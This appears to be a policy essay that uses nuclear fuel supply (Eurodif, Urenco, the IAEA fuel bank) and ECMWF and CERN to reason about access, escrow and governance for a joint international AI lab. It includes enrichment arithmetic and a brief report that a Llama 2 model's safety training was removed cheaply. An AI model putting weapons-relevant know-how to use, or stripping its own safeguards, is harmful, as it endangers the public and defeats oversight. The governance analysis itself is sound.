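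Assistance could multiply the risk that a country starts a nuclear weapons programme and still add little to it in absolute terms. The data Miller uses for 1954 to 2000 contain about 15 new weapons programmes in 6,198 country-years, or roughly one for every 400 years that a country was at risk. At that rate, a country has about a 5 per cent chance of starting a programme within 20 years. If assistance tripled the yearly risk (an invented figure), the chance would be about 14 per cent. Suppliers might still think that far too high, given the damage a nuclear weapon can do.

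The direction of cause is harder to establish. A government that privately wants the option of a bomb has a good reason to sign cooperation agreements, as Sweden's early plans show. Fuhrmann's model removes a country once its weapons programme begins, so later agreements can't distort the result, but a government may prepare quietly for years before researchers would say its programme had begun. *Correspondence*, by Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues, responded to Fuhrmann's article in the same journal in 2010. Kroenig's research supports a narrower claim, that the dozen countries that received sensitive assistance were more likely to acquire weapons.

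Brown and Kaplow (2014), in *Talking Peace, Making Weapons*, studied IAEA technical cooperation, which they call the most widely available source of nuclear assistance. Gartzke and Kroenig summarise the paper as finding that the programme makes proliferation more likely. Miller limits the finding to technical aid on the nuclear fuel cycle, which is more plausible because a project on processing uranium teaches skills that a weapons programme needs, while a project on treating cancer mostly doesn't. Even the narrower finding is uncomfortable for the IAEA, which inspects for weapons programmes and may have helped some of them.

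### Power reactors as a restraint

Miller tested whether countries with nuclear energy programmes were more likely to seek weapons. The answer depends on whether a reactor under construction counts.

| Definition of an energy programme | Yearly chance of starting a weapons programme, with one | Yearly chance without one | Starts implied by these rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power reactor operating | 0.17 per cent | 0.25 per cent | 1 with, 14 without |
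| Power reactor operating or under construction | 0.51 per cent | 0.20 per cent | 4 with, 11 without |

Neither difference is statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level, though the second comes fairly close. Miller then estimated nine models with different definitions and controls. The coefficient on energy programmes was negative in seven and significant in none. In the model that used the wider definition and controlled for wealth and industry, energy programmes were associated with 40 per cent higher odds of starting a weapons programme, while industrial capacity multiplied the odds by about seven. Once they had started, countries with energy programmes were only slightly more likely to acquire weapons than those without (four of nine, compared with three of eight). There are so few cases that reclassifying North Korea changes these rates to 50 and 29 per cent.

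Miller argues that reactors bring scrutiny and make sanctions more expensive, though he doesn't deny that they also increase a country's technical ability. In 60 declassified American intelligence assessments of countries seeking weapons, analysts underestimated the weapons programme in 15 per cent of cases where the country had an energy programme and 52 per cent where it did not. They also overestimated countries with energy programmes much more often, so the scrutiny produced more alarm but did not clearly improve accuracy. Countries seeking weapons faced American sanctions in 29 per cent of years if they had an energy programme and 9 per cent if they didn't.

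These restraints have failed several times. The United States waived its sanctions on India and Pakistan when it had other priorities. South African leaders expected sanctions to continue because of apartheid even if they gave up the bomb, so the sanctions gave them no reason to give it up. A threat to withdraw a benefit works only if the recipient expects to keep the benefit by complying.

Miller's results don't refute Fuhrmann's, because the two measured different things. Fuhrmann's data include more than 20 countries that signed agreements on nuclear power but never began building a reactor. Miller deliberately left out research reactors and general assistance, and he considers it almost a tautology that a bomb requires some nuclear knowledge. Hymans (2011) goes further, arguing that civilian cooperation may often hamper the growth of developing countries' weapons capacity. The case that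 sensitive assistance spreads weapons is fairly strong, but it is still disputed whether ordinary training and reactors do so. About 15 weapons programmes are too few to settle the question statistically.

### What carries over to AI

API access seems safer than a reactor in one respect, because an expelled member would keep its saved answers but wouldn't have learned how to train a frontier model. Employment at the joint lab is a better comparison with nuclear training, because scientists seconded from member states would learn the lab's methods and eventually go home. If Fuhrmann is right about the risk of sharing knowledge, the lab should worry more about its research posts than its API accounts, although members would probably value the posts highly and want them shared fairly.

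Verification is harder for AI. According to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Governance of Dual-Use Technologies*, the IAEA treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, or eight kilograms of plutonium, as a significant quantity. Inspectors can add what a plant had at the start to what it received, subtract what it shipped and what it still holds, and investigate if any material is missing. This method doesn't work for data, because a thief who copies a dataset leaves the original in place. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes and fits on one portable drive.

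Chips for Peace and similar schemes rely on chips because they can be counted. But even nuclear inspectors can account only for the material they know about. Wasil and colleagues recount that an opposition group, rather than the IAEA, publicly exposed Iran's secret nuclear work in 2002.

An API would give the joint lab some of the visibility that Miller says suppliers get from nuclear energy programmes, because the lab could see members' queries. It would reveal much less about a hidden training run. The lab would also have less leverage than nuclear suppliers, because a state that lost its API account could download an open model the same day. By contrast, Miller reports that only 12 countries made fuel rods for the most common type of reactor in 2017, and 11 of them belonged to the suppliers' group. Miller also cites research suggesting that suppliers relax their conditions when they compete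 for customers. A joint lab could do the same if a rival group offered AI access on easier terms.

Iran's experience is relevant to how members would respond if they did not get the access they were promised. Under a 2015 agreement, Iran limited its nuclear programme and accepted extensive inspections in return for relief from sanctions. The United States withdrew in 2018 and reimposed its sanctions. Wasil and colleagues note that Iran kept to the limits at first, as IAEA reports confirmed, but began to abandon them as the American sanctions intensified.

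## Supplying enriched uranium without the means to enrich it

Nuclear suppliers have long offered customers reactor fuel without the enrichment technology needed to make it, just as a joint lab would use an API to offer its models' outputs without the technology that produces them. Natural uranium contains about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Most power reactors need 3 to 5 per cent, and a bomb typically needs about 90 per cent. The same machines, today mostly fast-spinning centrifuges, can produce either, so the owner of an enrichment plant can make weapons material by running the uranium through them again.

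Engineers measure the effort in separative work units. Uranium with a fraction *x* of uranium-235 has the value

*V*(*x*) = (1 − 2*x*) ln((1 − *x*)/*x*)

per kilogram, and the work a plant does is the total value of what comes out minus the total value of what went in. Making a kilogram of 90 per cent uranium from natural uranium takes about 193 units if the waste still contains 0.3 per cent. Starting from 4 per cent fuel, it takes only about 50, if the plant stops once the waste is back at the natural level. Reactor fuel therefore already embodies about three quarters of the work needed for a bomb. The work that goes into refuelling a large reactor once, with about 20 tonnes of uranium, could instead produce about 20 of the IAEA's significant quantities of weapons material.

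### The "denatured" material of 1946

The first plan to share the product and withhold the technology came from a US government panel led by Dean Acheson, then under-secretary of state, and David Lilienthal, chairman of the Tennessee Valley Authority. Nuclear Policy 101's lecture *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report and the Baruch Plan* (2021) names Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime director of Los Alamos, as the plan's key author. Under the plan, an international authority would own every uranium mine, enrichment plant and plutonium factory. Countries could run any facility that was physically incapable of contributing to a weapon, whatever its operators intended.

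A chapter reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* lists what the panel considered safe: radioactive tracers for medicine and science, small research reactors and, more hesitantly, large power reactors running on "denatured" uranium or plutonium. Denaturing meant mixing in another isotope of the same element so that the material would still work in a reactor but not in a bomb. Chemical methods can't separate isotopes, so anyone trying to undo the mixing would have needed an industrial plant. The panel thought turning one reactor's fuel into a few bombs might take two or three years.

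The panel deliberately chose not to propose a complete monopoly because it thought one would be hard to live under and might lose the plan its support. Denaturing let the panel open about half of atomic power to competition. Time magazine called the panel's statement about denaturing the "heart & soul" of the report.

Twelve days later, a press release of 9 April, the U.S. Department of State's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946), printed a correction by twelve Manhattan Project scientists, including Oppenheimer. They wrote that denaturing alone could not provide adequate safety, and that in some cases it would make a bomb much less effective without preventing one. Building a separation plant and processing enough material for a significant number of bombs would probably take one to three years, but a country that already had such a plant would need only months.

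Bomb designers didn't even have to remove the denaturant from plutonium. The denaturant, plutonium-240, emits stray neutrons that can set off the chain reaction too early, which would have spoiled a bomb as primitive as the one dropped on Nagasaki. Nuclear Policy 101 explains that designers already had ideas for getting around this problem, including hollow cores, and proved them in tests in the late 1940s. In 1962 the United States exploded a device made with reactor-grade plutonium, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Additional Information Concerning Underground Nuclear Weapon Test of Reactor-Grade Plutonium*. The government didn't declassify the test until 1977. Jones (2013), in *What Was the Pu-240 Content of the Plutonium...?*, notes that the test's details remain controversial because officials have released so few.

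The Soviet Union rejected the plan, so the authority never distributed any denatured plutonium. If it had, it couldn't have recovered the material just by revising its judgment that denatured plutonium was hard to use in weapons.

A joint lab that certified a model as safe to share would be making a similar judgement, based on tests that can miss dangerous abilities. Someone might later bring out those abilities by prompting the model better or connecting it to more powerful tools, much as weapon designers learned to make bombs from plutonium that contains plutonium-240.

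If the lab gave out weights, a recipient could also undo the safeguards. Nearly all the computing goes into producing the weights, and removing a model's refusals takes very little more. In 2023, Gade and colleagues undid the safety training of one of Meta's Llama 2 models for less than $200. An accurate certificate would therefore follow the example of the scientists' correction and estimate how much time, skill and computing power a recipient would need to make the model dangerous. The estimated time would be shorter for recipients that already had data centres.

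API access makes a mistaken safety certificate much easier to correct, because the lab can withdraw the model. The lab would still have to keep testing. The 1946 panel warned that the line between safe and dangerous "will not stay fixed", and said that an agency unable to re-examine it would not deserve confidence. The twelve scientists also blamed some of the public's misunderstanding on the classification of technical facts. A joint lab would have good reasons to keep its most alarming test results secret, but its members would then need their own testers with access to those results.

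### Iran's share in Eurodif

A separate problem is whether a customer can rely on a supplier that keeps the technology. The best-known case is Iran's experience with Eurodif. According to Arms Control Today's *Iran and Foreign Enrichment*, Eurodif was an enrichment company founded in 1973, and its partners were Belgium, France, Iran, Italy and Spain. The plant was in France, under French law, and only France had access to the technology. The other partners supplied money and bought the enriched uranium.

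Iran held its share of Eurodif through a Franco-Iranian company called Sofidif. FAS's *Iran Owned Part of Eurodif* quotes a report that Iran owned 40 per cent of Sofidif, which owned 25 per cent of Eurodif, so Iran's indirect share was 10 per cent. In 1974 the Shah lent the French Atomic Energy Commission $1 billion to build the plant, and the loan entitled Iran to buy a tenth of the output. Iran paid another $180 million in 1977 for future enrichment.

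The plant began operating in 1979, the year of Iran's revolution. Ayatollah Khomeini had little interest in nuclear power at first, and his government cancelled the agreement and stopped paying. Iran then demanded its loan back with interest, while French companies demanded compensation for the cancelled contracts. Some of them went to court to seize the loan repayments, as the summary of *Islamic Republic of Iran and Others v. Société Eurodif and Others* (2021) records.

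The dispute became linked to unrelated ones. When the two governments reached an agreement on the loan in October 1986, French officials hoped that Iran would help free French hostages in Lebanon, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Hope for hostages in settlement of Iranian loan*. MEES's *Financial and Banking News* reports that France agreed to repay $330 million and the two sides sent the rest to arbitration.

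By 1991 Iran wanted nuclear power again. The foreign ministers were about to sign a final settlement in July when Iran asked for enriched uranium, and the signing fell through, according to French newspapers cited in the Los Angeles Times' *Iranian Request for Uranium Brings Talks With France to a Halt*. France maintained that the supply contract had expired in 1990. The settlement at the end of the year gave Iran $1.6 billion, which after 17 years of inflation was worth considerably less than the original loan. Iran kept its shares and could collect dividends, but the French Ministry of Foreign Affairs later explained that under the 1991 agreements it had no access to the technology and no right to take enriched uranium.

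Iranian officials cite the French refusal as proof that foreign suppliers are unreliable and that Iran must enrich for itself. Iran abandoned the contract first, which weakens their case, and they may also have wanted enrichment for other reasons and found Eurodif a convenient argument. But the episode shows that a government can own part of an enrichment company, pay more than a billion dollars in advance, and never receive any fuel. Members of a joint lab should ask for a right to use its models and results, because shares and a seat on the board don't guarantee access. They would also do better to pay each year for the access they receive than to finance the lab with a large loan.

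### What Urenco's partners shared

Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands chose to share enrichment technology when they set up their company, Urenco, under a 1970 treaty. Arms Control Today describes this as an advantage over Eurodif. Partners without access to the technology lack the information to judge decisions about the plant, such as whether to invest in new machines. Ordinary members of a joint AI lab would have the same difficulty if only the host's scientists understood how the lab's models worked.

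Sharing centrifuge technology also exposed it to theft. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked in the early 1970s for a Dutch contractor that helped to develop Urenco's centrifuges. He went home in 1975 with centrifuge designs and the names of companies that made the parts. Pakistan used this information to enrich uranium for its bombs, and Khan's network later sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Iran had received nothing from the consortium it partly owned, but it built its programme on technology stolen from Urenco, which it had never joined. Its first centrifuges descended from the Dutch designs.

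Khan's theft is imperfect evidence against sharing between governments, because he worked for a contractor and a purely Dutch project would have employed contractors too. But each additional partner brings in more companies and more people who know part of the secret. Urenco's successors later found a compromise. A company they own jointly with the French supplies sealed centrifuges to plants in France and the United States, so the operators can run the machines without learning how to build them.

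### A fuel reserve in Kazakhstan

The IAEA has tried to make supply more dependable without spreading enrichment technology. It owns a reserve of 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium hexafluoride at the Ulba Metallurgical Plant in eastern Kazakhstan. The IAEA estimates that this is enough to load an empty 1,000-megawatt reactor once or refuel it three times.

The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit organisation, proposed the idea in 2006. The investor Warren Buffett offered $50 million if governments added $100 million, according to Al Bayan's *بنك الوقود النووي في كازخستان*. The United States gave nearly $50 million, the EU about $32 million, the United Arab Emirates and Kuwait $10 million each, Norway $5 million and Kazakhstan $400,000. World Nuclear News' *IAEA and Kazakhstan agree to create nuclear fuel bank* puts the total at $150 million, enough for at least the first ten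 years. The IAEA's board approved the reserve in 2010, but the first uranium didn't arrive until October 2019. Negotiators needed agreements with Kazakhstan on hosting the reserve, and with Russia and China on moving the uranium in and out.

A government can buy from the reserve if it meets three conditions, which the IAEA sets out in a leaflet:

- Something has disrupted the supply of enriched uranium to one of its nuclear power plants.
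- It can't get a replacement on the market, from another government or in any other way.
- It has a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the IAEA and is complying with it.

The IAEA's director general decides whether a request qualifies and keeps the board informed. The buying country must pay the full cost of restocking. The IAEA also says the board must not be considering any safeguards issue about that country. This condition excludes Iran, whose safeguards record the board has disputed for more than two decades, and it could exclude other states that have particular reason to fear having their supply cut off.

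The Astana Times' *IAEA Low-Enriched Uranium Bank Stores 90 Tons of Nuclear Fuel* reports that nobody had asked for any of the uranium when the plant's operator spoke to a news agency. The lack of requests could mean either that the reserve discourages suppliers from cutting customers off, since a customer with a fallback is harder to pressure, or that the commercial market is reliable enough that nobody needs the reserve.

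### Why states kept the right to enrich

A government that uses the reserve doesn't have to promise not to enrich. The IAEA states that the reserve doesn't affect members' rights to build their own fuel plants. An NTI vice-president said only that he hoped the reserve would make countries confident enough not to build expensive plants of their own.

Stronger proposals, such as President Bush's in 2004, failed. Bush suggested that suppliers refuse enrichment equipment to any state without a working enrichment plant and guarantee fuel to states that gave up enrichment. Many governments objected, including some that had no plans to enrich uranium. They read Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty as protecting their right to do so. The treaty already separated states with nuclear weapons from those without, and they disliked adding a division between states that could enrich and states that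 could not. Argentina, Brazil and South Africa were among those that abstained when the IAEA's board approved the reserve.

The participation condition, *d*(*m* − *o*) + *s* > *c*, helps explain the refusals. Most reactor operators could already buy fuel from several companies, so an additional guarantee hardly raised *m* above *o*. But permanently giving up enrichment meant losing an option that might become valuable in a shortage or if a neighbour built a bomb. A country with uranium mines might also lose a profitable industry. The cost *c* could therefore be substantial even for a state with no centrifuges, and a guarantee it never expected to use did little to offset it.

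The United Arab Emirates did accept such an arrangement, renouncing enrichment in its 2009 nuclear agreement with the United States, but it got access to a whole reactor industry in return and had no enrichment programme to dismantle. It also obtained the right to reopen the agreement if Washington gave a neighbour better terms. A joint lab could offer members a similar clause, so that states could sign early without worrying that a tougher negotiator would later keep its right to train large models.

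### A shared plant for Iran

Governments have repeatedly tried to settle the dispute over Iran's enrichment with a joint venture. Russia proposed one on Russian soil in 2005. Iran gave conflicting responses, and Arms Control Today suggested that the memory of Eurodif might explain its reluctance. In the spring of 2025, American, Iranian and Omani negotiators discussed a regional consortium that could supply Iran and its Gulf neighbours. Iran wanted the plant on its own territory, but the United States wanted it elsewhere. The bombing of Iran's nuclear sites that June ended the talks.

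The idea returned in February 2026, when a senior Iranian official told Reuters that Iran would consider joining a regional consortium, sending half of its most highly enriched uranium abroad and diluting the rest (Mint, *Iran signals willingness to make nuclear concessions in exchange for sanctions relief*). In exchange, Iran wanted sanctions relief and recognition of its right to enrich. i24NEWS's *Iran to propose to US a temporary halt to uranium enrichment* describes a version in which Iran would suspend most nuclear activity for three to five years before joining the consortium. The United States wanted Iran to dismantle its three main sites permanently.

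Accounts of the talks conflict. Avaz's *Novi prijedlozi Irana*, relaying the Wall Street Journal, reports that Iran proposed a consortium to make fuel plates but insisted on making them in Iran, which American officials rejected. Iranian sources in a Guardian story, relayed in VietNamNet's *Đề xuất bất ngờ của Iran về làm giàu uranium*, denied that anyone had raised a consortium. Sputnik's *Trump Agrees to In-Country Dilution of Iran’s Enriched Uranium* (2026) dates the United States and Israel's attack on Iran to 28 February.

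Later negotiations have concentrated on the uranium Iran already has, including about 440 kilograms enriched to 60 per cent. RFE/RL's *Iran's Uranium Stockpile May Put Kazakhstan At The Center* reported in June that Kazakhstan might store it, though Al Bayan cites specialists who warn that the fuel bank has no legal authority to accept highly enriched uranium. A draft framework in late October listed sending the stockpile to an agreed third country as one option, according to The New Indian Express' *Iran-US draft proposes uranium transfer, Hormuz reopening within 7 days* (2026). By early November nobody had agreed to build a shared plant. Iran sent Washington a new proposal through Qatar at that time but would discuss it only after the United States had met seven demands, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Iran reviews mediators' proposals on nuclear program's future*.

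The location mattered so much because it determined who would keep the plant if the partnership collapsed. A plant in Iran could have been used for a weapons programme, while one abroad would have left Iran as dependent as it was on Eurodif. The members of a joint lab would face a similar argument about where to put the computers that hold its model weights.

### What makes a promise of supply believable

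Eurodif and the fuel bank suggest three things that a cautious customer should look for.

| Condition | In the nuclear fuel trade | For API access |
|---|---|---|
| A stock outside the suppliers' control | 90 tonnes owned by the IAEA in Kazakhstan | A working copy of the model, with chips to run it, under a separate operator |
| Release rules fixed in advance | Published criteria, applied by the IAEA's director general | A written trigger, such as 48 hours without service, applied by an official the host can't dismiss |
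| Several suppliers | Enrichment companies in several countries, plus Russian and American reserves | At least two operators under governments unlikely to act together |

Eurodif met none of these conditions for Iran. The fuel bank meets them fairly well, but it isn't fully independent, because Russia and China are suppliers themselves and control the routes that the IAEA arranged. The ban on distorting the market also keeps the bank small. It could help one country that has one large reactor, but not several countries at once.

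AI differs most from nuclear fuel in how easily a customer can stockpile it. Suppose cut-offs last six months on average, with exponentially distributed lengths. A customer with enough fuel for *T* months would run short in a fraction *e*^(−*T*/6) of them, so an 18-month stock would run out in about one cut-off in 20. An API user can save old answers but can't store answers to questions it hasn't thought of yet, so *T* is effectively zero and every cut-off leaves it short. The 2026 order against foreign users of Claude took effect the same evening. A reserve for AI would have to start working within hours, whereas the IAEA can take weeks to consider a request for uranium.

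### Would escrow defeat the purpose?

Putting weights in escrow would mean leaving a copy with a third party, who would release it only if the lab broke its promise. Software companies sometimes do this with their source code, so that customers can maintain a program if its supplier goes bankrupt.

Handing escrowed weights to a member would defeat the purpose of withholding them. A reactor uses up its fuel, and a state without an enrichment plant can't turn that fuel into uranium for a bomb. Weights don't run out, and their holder can alter and copy them, so handing them over would be closer to supplying the enrichment plant than the fuel. A member that wanted the weights would also have a reason to provoke a cut-off.

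A standby operator could avoid this by holding an encrypted copy of the weights in another country. If members were cut off, the operator would run the model and restore their API access. They would still receive only the model's answers, not its weights. The lab could use a standard technique called secret sharing to split the decryption key among several states, so that no single state could decrypt the copy.

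The number of states needed to open the copy matters a great deal. Suppose nine states hold parts of the key, and each independently has a 90 per cent chance of cooperating with a justified request and a 10 per cent chance with an unjustified one. If any one state could open the copy, an unjustified request would succeed 61 per cent of the time. If all nine had to agree, a justified request would succeed only 39 per cent of the time. If five had to agree, justified requests would succeed 99.9 per cent of the time and unjustified ones about 0.1 per cent. Real governments wouldn't decide independently, so the keyholders should come from different alliances.

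Besides a key, the standby operator would need enough chips for at least the members' essential work, staff who could run the service and watch for misuse, and every new version of the model. Members should insist on regular drills, because an untested copy might turn out to be damaged or out of date. Researchers could use the chips between emergencies. The site would be another target for thieves, so it would have to be as secure as the lab.

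The lab could reduce that danger by depositing an older, weaker model. But by the time a general-purpose model was harmless enough to deposit with few precautions, members could probably download an equally good open model. A standby copy is more useful for work in which open models lag further behind, such as finding flaws in software, but attackers would especially want to steal a model that does this well.

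## The European weather centre: from members-only forecasts to open data

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) is a jointly owned institution that has supplied its members reliably for decades, unlike Eurodif, which never delivered any fuel to Iran, one of its part-owners. ECMWF runs computer models of the atmosphere and issues forecasts up to about 15 days ahead. Member governments used to get all its forecasts at no extra charge, while most other users had to buy them. In October 2025 ECMWF opened its full catalogue of current forecasts to everyone, and its members still fund the centre.

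ECMWF is not part of the European Union. Its 23 Member States include Britain, Switzerland, Serbia and Türkiye. Another 12 Co-operating States, such as Israel, Morocco and Georgia, also pay contributions but have fewer rights. The headquarters are in Reading, England, the supercomputer is in Bologna, and a third office is in Bonn.

### How states pay, vote and leave

ECMWF's *Amended Convention Establishing the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts* (2005) bases each member's contribution on its average national income over three years. ECMWF's *Financial Statements of Account 2024* put the contributions from all 35 states at £62.7 million, so a state with a 1 per cent share would have paid about £627,000. Total revenue that year was £189.2 million, of which £82.3 million came from external funding, including payments for work on EU programmes, and £12.6 million from sales of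 forecasts and data.

Every Member State has one vote on the Council, the governing body. But the budget, the work programme and the rules for distributing data need the support of two thirds of the members, and those members must together provide two thirds of the contributions. In the provisional scale of the early 1970s, West Germany's share was 21.12 per cent, France's 19.75 and Britain's 16.66, so any two of them could have blocked a budget, but none could have done so alone. A joint AI lab could use a similar rule to protect its largest funders without giving each of them a veto.

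A state that joins late makes a one-off payment towards what the others have already spent, and the Council normally deducts this from the existing members' contributions. The deduction gives existing members a financial reason to welcome newcomers. The payment also reduces the advantage of waiting for other countries to pay first.

A state that gives notice to leave ECMWF remains a member until the end of the second financial year after the year of notice, and it must still help pay for commitments that ECMWF made before then. If departures raise the other members' contributions by a fifth, ECMWF dissolves unless the Council votes to keep it going. When states with a combined share *x* leave and the budget stays the same, the remaining members' contributions rise by *x*/(1 − *x*), which reaches one fifth when *x* is one sixth. On the provisional scale, West Germany or France could have triggered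 the clause by leaving on its own, but Britain's share was slightly too small.

The dissolution clause discourages large members from free riding, since their departure could end the agreement. But a small state could leave without endangering the forecasts.

### What outsiders had to buy

Members' weather services received the forecasts in real time. They could also use ECMWF's archive and supercomputers, and had free licences to its software and technical knowledge for their own forecasting. Weather services elsewhere got some data under arrangements made through the World Meteorological Organization, a UN agency. ECMWF set the fees for other users in coordination with its members, and the Council capped the charge for data.

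A weather forecast is close to an ideal club good because it is worthless once the day it covers has passed. ECMWF could therefore exclude a former member by no longer sending it new forecasts. The members chose to give up exclusive access even though it was easy to enforce.

The money at stake was fairly small. Sales made up about 7 per cent of ECMWF's revenue in 2024, and states could have replaced this income by raising their contributions by a fifth. A joint lab that earned much of its budget from non-members would find it harder to give its product away.

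### Opening the catalogue

The Council approved a gradual opening in December 2019, according to ECMWF's announcement of the final step. A later article on its data services mentions a unanimous Council decision in December 2020. These may have been two stages of the same policy. The main releases were:

- January 2022: a first large set of forecast data, on a grid with points about 45 km apart.
- 2024: a finer grid of about 28 km, along with forecasts from ECMWF's new AI system.
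- 1 October 2025: the entire real-time catalogue, at full resolution and a year ahead of schedule.

ECMWF's stated reasons for opening its data were open science, a wider trend towards open weather data, and the UN's campaign to give every country early warnings of dangerous weather. Excluding countries from forecasts that help protect people from storms is hard to defend, and a joint AI lab would have the same difficulty excluding countries from its medical research.

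Anyone may reuse ECMWF's forecasts, even commercially, if they credit the centre, but obtaining the data can still cost money. ECMWF (2025) said that only a subset, at 25 km resolution, was available free online, and that users who wanted faster or larger deliveries might have to pay. It planned to add 9 km forecasts to the free subset later in 2026, with a two-hour delay. Outsiders may not need to wait, because the weather-data provider Open-Meteo said in *ECMWF transitions to open data* (2025) that it was already redistributing the main 9 km forecast without any additional delay.

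| Benefit | Member States | Co-operating States | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time forecasts | All, at no extra charge | All, at no extra charge | All under an open licence, but delivery may cost money |
| Archive | Access, with permanent storage | Access, with temporary storage | €3,000 a year for commercial users; ECMWF may waive the fee for researchers |
| Computing | A share of the supercomputers | Basic facilities only | None by right |
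| Vote on the Council | Yes | No | No |

The number of high-volume users with a paid licence grew by 46 per cent between 2020 and the announcement of full opening, even though ECMWF was making more of its data free. They were presumably paying for prompt, dependable delivery and technical support. A joint lab could similarly publish many of its results and still give members a better service than outsiders.

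### Publishing the models too

ECMWF has also opened its models. Its older system, the Integrated Forecasting System (IFS), calculates the weather from the laws of physics. Universities and other institutions could obtain a portable version, OpenIFS, but only under licences that created paperwork and left outside researchers working with older versions. On 5 March 2026 ECMWF released the OpenIFS code for anyone to use or modify. Its director-general, Florian Pappenberger, hoped this would speed up innovation and collaboration.

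The newer Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS), which was trained on past weather, became operational in February 2025 and uses about a thousandth as much energy per forecast as the physical model. According to ECMWF's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), AIFS outperformed the physical model on most measures, typically reducing medium-range errors by 5 to 15 per cent. The physical model is still necessary for fine detail, because it has a resolution of 9 km, compared with 31 km for the AI system's ensemble version.

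Anyone can download the AIFS weights. ECMWF first published the weights of an early version, and said in *First AIFS model weights are now open* that it wanted to make its work more transparent and easier to reproduce. It has also published the weights of the second ensemble version, which produces many forecasts to show the range of likely weather. The licence allows commercial use.

Someone who downloads either model still can't replace ECMWF, because both models need an accurate description of the current weather as a starting point. ECMWF collects 800 million observations a day and feeds about 60 million of them into the physical model. It also restricts one service that prepares starting data for experiments with OpenIFS. ECMWF's *Data Support News* (2026) says this service is for research and education in Member and Co-operating States.

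A general-purpose AI model needs no such daily supply of data, so a joint lab that published its weights would keep much less of an advantage than ECMWF did.

### Why governments still pay

Estonia's decision to become a Member State is the clearest evidence of what membership is worth apart from the forecasts. Estonia had been a Co-operating State since 2005 and already had full access to ECMWF's products. Full membership, which began on 1 December 2020, added a share of the supercomputing and archive resources and a vote on the Council (ECMWF, 2020). Taimar Ala, head of the Estonian Environment Agency, said full membership had been a goal for more than a decade and that he looked forward to making more use of the supercomputer.

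Computing time can explain only part of what members pay. They share a quarter of the supercomputing capacity. ECMWF spent £23.6 million on computing in 2024, so their share cost about £5.9 million, less than a tenth of states' contributions. This estimate leaves out some staff costs and the building, which Italy provides free, but even with those included, members would be paying far more than their computing time costs to supply. The time may be worth more than it costs to a small country that couldn't justify buying its own supercomputer.

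Influence is probably more important. National weather services build their own forecasts and warnings on ECMWF's, so they care about what it improves next and how reliably it delivers its forecasts. When Pappenberger visited Austria in May 2026, for example, the discussions covered the difficulty of forecasting alpine weather. ECMWF (2026) reports that the Council also considered how much computing power the centre would need in coming years. A large member has a simpler reason to pay, since the forecasts it relies on would get worse, or stop, without its money.

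Co-operating States have some influence without a vote. They have an advisory committee, and their staff can attend ECMWF's training courses. Two of them, Latvia and Morocco, recently joined a project in which 17 national weather services are developing machine-learning tools with ECMWF. A joint AI lab could offer a similar lower tier to states that wanted training and practical help but weren't ready to accept every obligation of membership.

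Jobs and contracts are a weaker explanation. The convention forbids ECMWF from reserving posts for nationals of any Member State, and at the end of 2024 its 529 staff came from more than 30 countries. Hundreds of organisations across Europe had contracts or subcontracts for its work on EU programmes in 2025, but the EU funds those programmes. Hosting an office is more valuable, but only a few members can do so. Bonn won an international competition to host one in 2020 and had 222 of ECMWF's 578 staff by 2025.

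Scientific standing may matter too, especially to a small weather service whose researchers get to work with a leading centre. Ivan Guettler, who directs Croatia's weather service, said in 2026 that it couldn't on its own fulfil its responsibility to warn the public. The need for cooperation is a good reason for ECMWF to exist, but it doesn't explain why Croatia should pay for forecasts that others would fund anyway.

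Habit is harder to rule out as a reason for members staying. In mid-2026 ECMWF still had 23 Member States and 12 Co-operating States, the same numbers as before the full opening. The *Annual Report 2025*, published that June, mentions no state that had joined, left or given notice to leave. But a government that gave notice on the day the catalogue opened would remain a member until the end of 2027, so stable membership so far is weak evidence that members are happy to pay for open data. Their behaviour over the next few budgets will be better evidence.

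### Jobs and contracts at CERN

CERN, which many AI proposals take as their model, has a founding convention that requires it to publish its scientific work and excludes work for military purposes. Physicists in non-member countries can read its results, so governments must have reasons to join other than access to those results.

Estonia signed its first cooperation agreement with CERN in 1996, applied for membership in 2018, became an associate member in 2021 and has since become the 24th full member. Via Baltica's *Estonia* lists the benefits as a vote on CERN's council and better chances for Estonians to work there and for Estonian companies to bid for contracts. Ireland has also become an associate member, and *Ireland joins CERN* mentions research programmes and industrial contracts among the country's gains.

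Jobs and contracts are easier to confine to members than knowledge is, because several countries can use the same discovery but only one person can fill a post and only one company can win a contract. Governments can also point to jobs and contracts to show taxpayers what they get for their money. ECMWF shows that a joint institution doesn't have to reserve posts for its members' citizens, but a joint AI lab with little else to offer might want to.

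Some of these benefits would be dangerous at an AI lab. A company supplying cooling equipment would learn little about how to train a model, but one hired to write training software could learn a lot. ECMWF can safely take staff on secondment from national agencies and train nearly 2,000 people from its Member and Co-operating States in a year. A joint AI lab would have to be more selective, for the same reason that training nuclear scientists was risky.

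### Where the comparison with AI fails

Better weather forecasts can help an army plan an attack, but they are much less dangerous than an AI model that can break into a power grid. ECMWF's members could therefore publish the weights of their AI system without worrying much about misuse. At a joint AI lab, ECMWF's two-thirds rule for data policy would be too weak for releasing dangerous model weights, because nobody can reverse the release. The same rule would be enough for releasing ordinary scientific results.

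The other major difference is that ECMWF's members give up little by joining. They pay a modest fee and can go on building whatever weather models they like. Météo-France, for example, has developed its own forecasting system alongside ECMWF for nearly 40 years, using shared code. In 2024, all 35 states together paid £62.7 million (about $80 million), less than the $100 million of free use that Anthropic promised participants in Project Glasswing. When *c* in the participation condition is this small, a vote and some computing time can be enough to justify membership.

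Neither these benefits nor contracts like CERN's would be nearly enough to compensate the United States or China for restraining their AI companies. The weather centre is a better guide to what would attract states without frontier developers. Subsidised computing, training and real influence over the lab's priorities might persuade these states to join, even if the lab published most of its scientific results.

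ECMWF also had more time to adapt its rules than an AI lab would. An amendment to its convention takes effect only after every Member State accepts it. The current text dates from August 2005 but came into force in June 2010. Changing an AI treaty's compute threshold could take as long under the same procedure. If better methods halved the compute needed for a given capability each year, the threshold would be about 30 times too high after five years.
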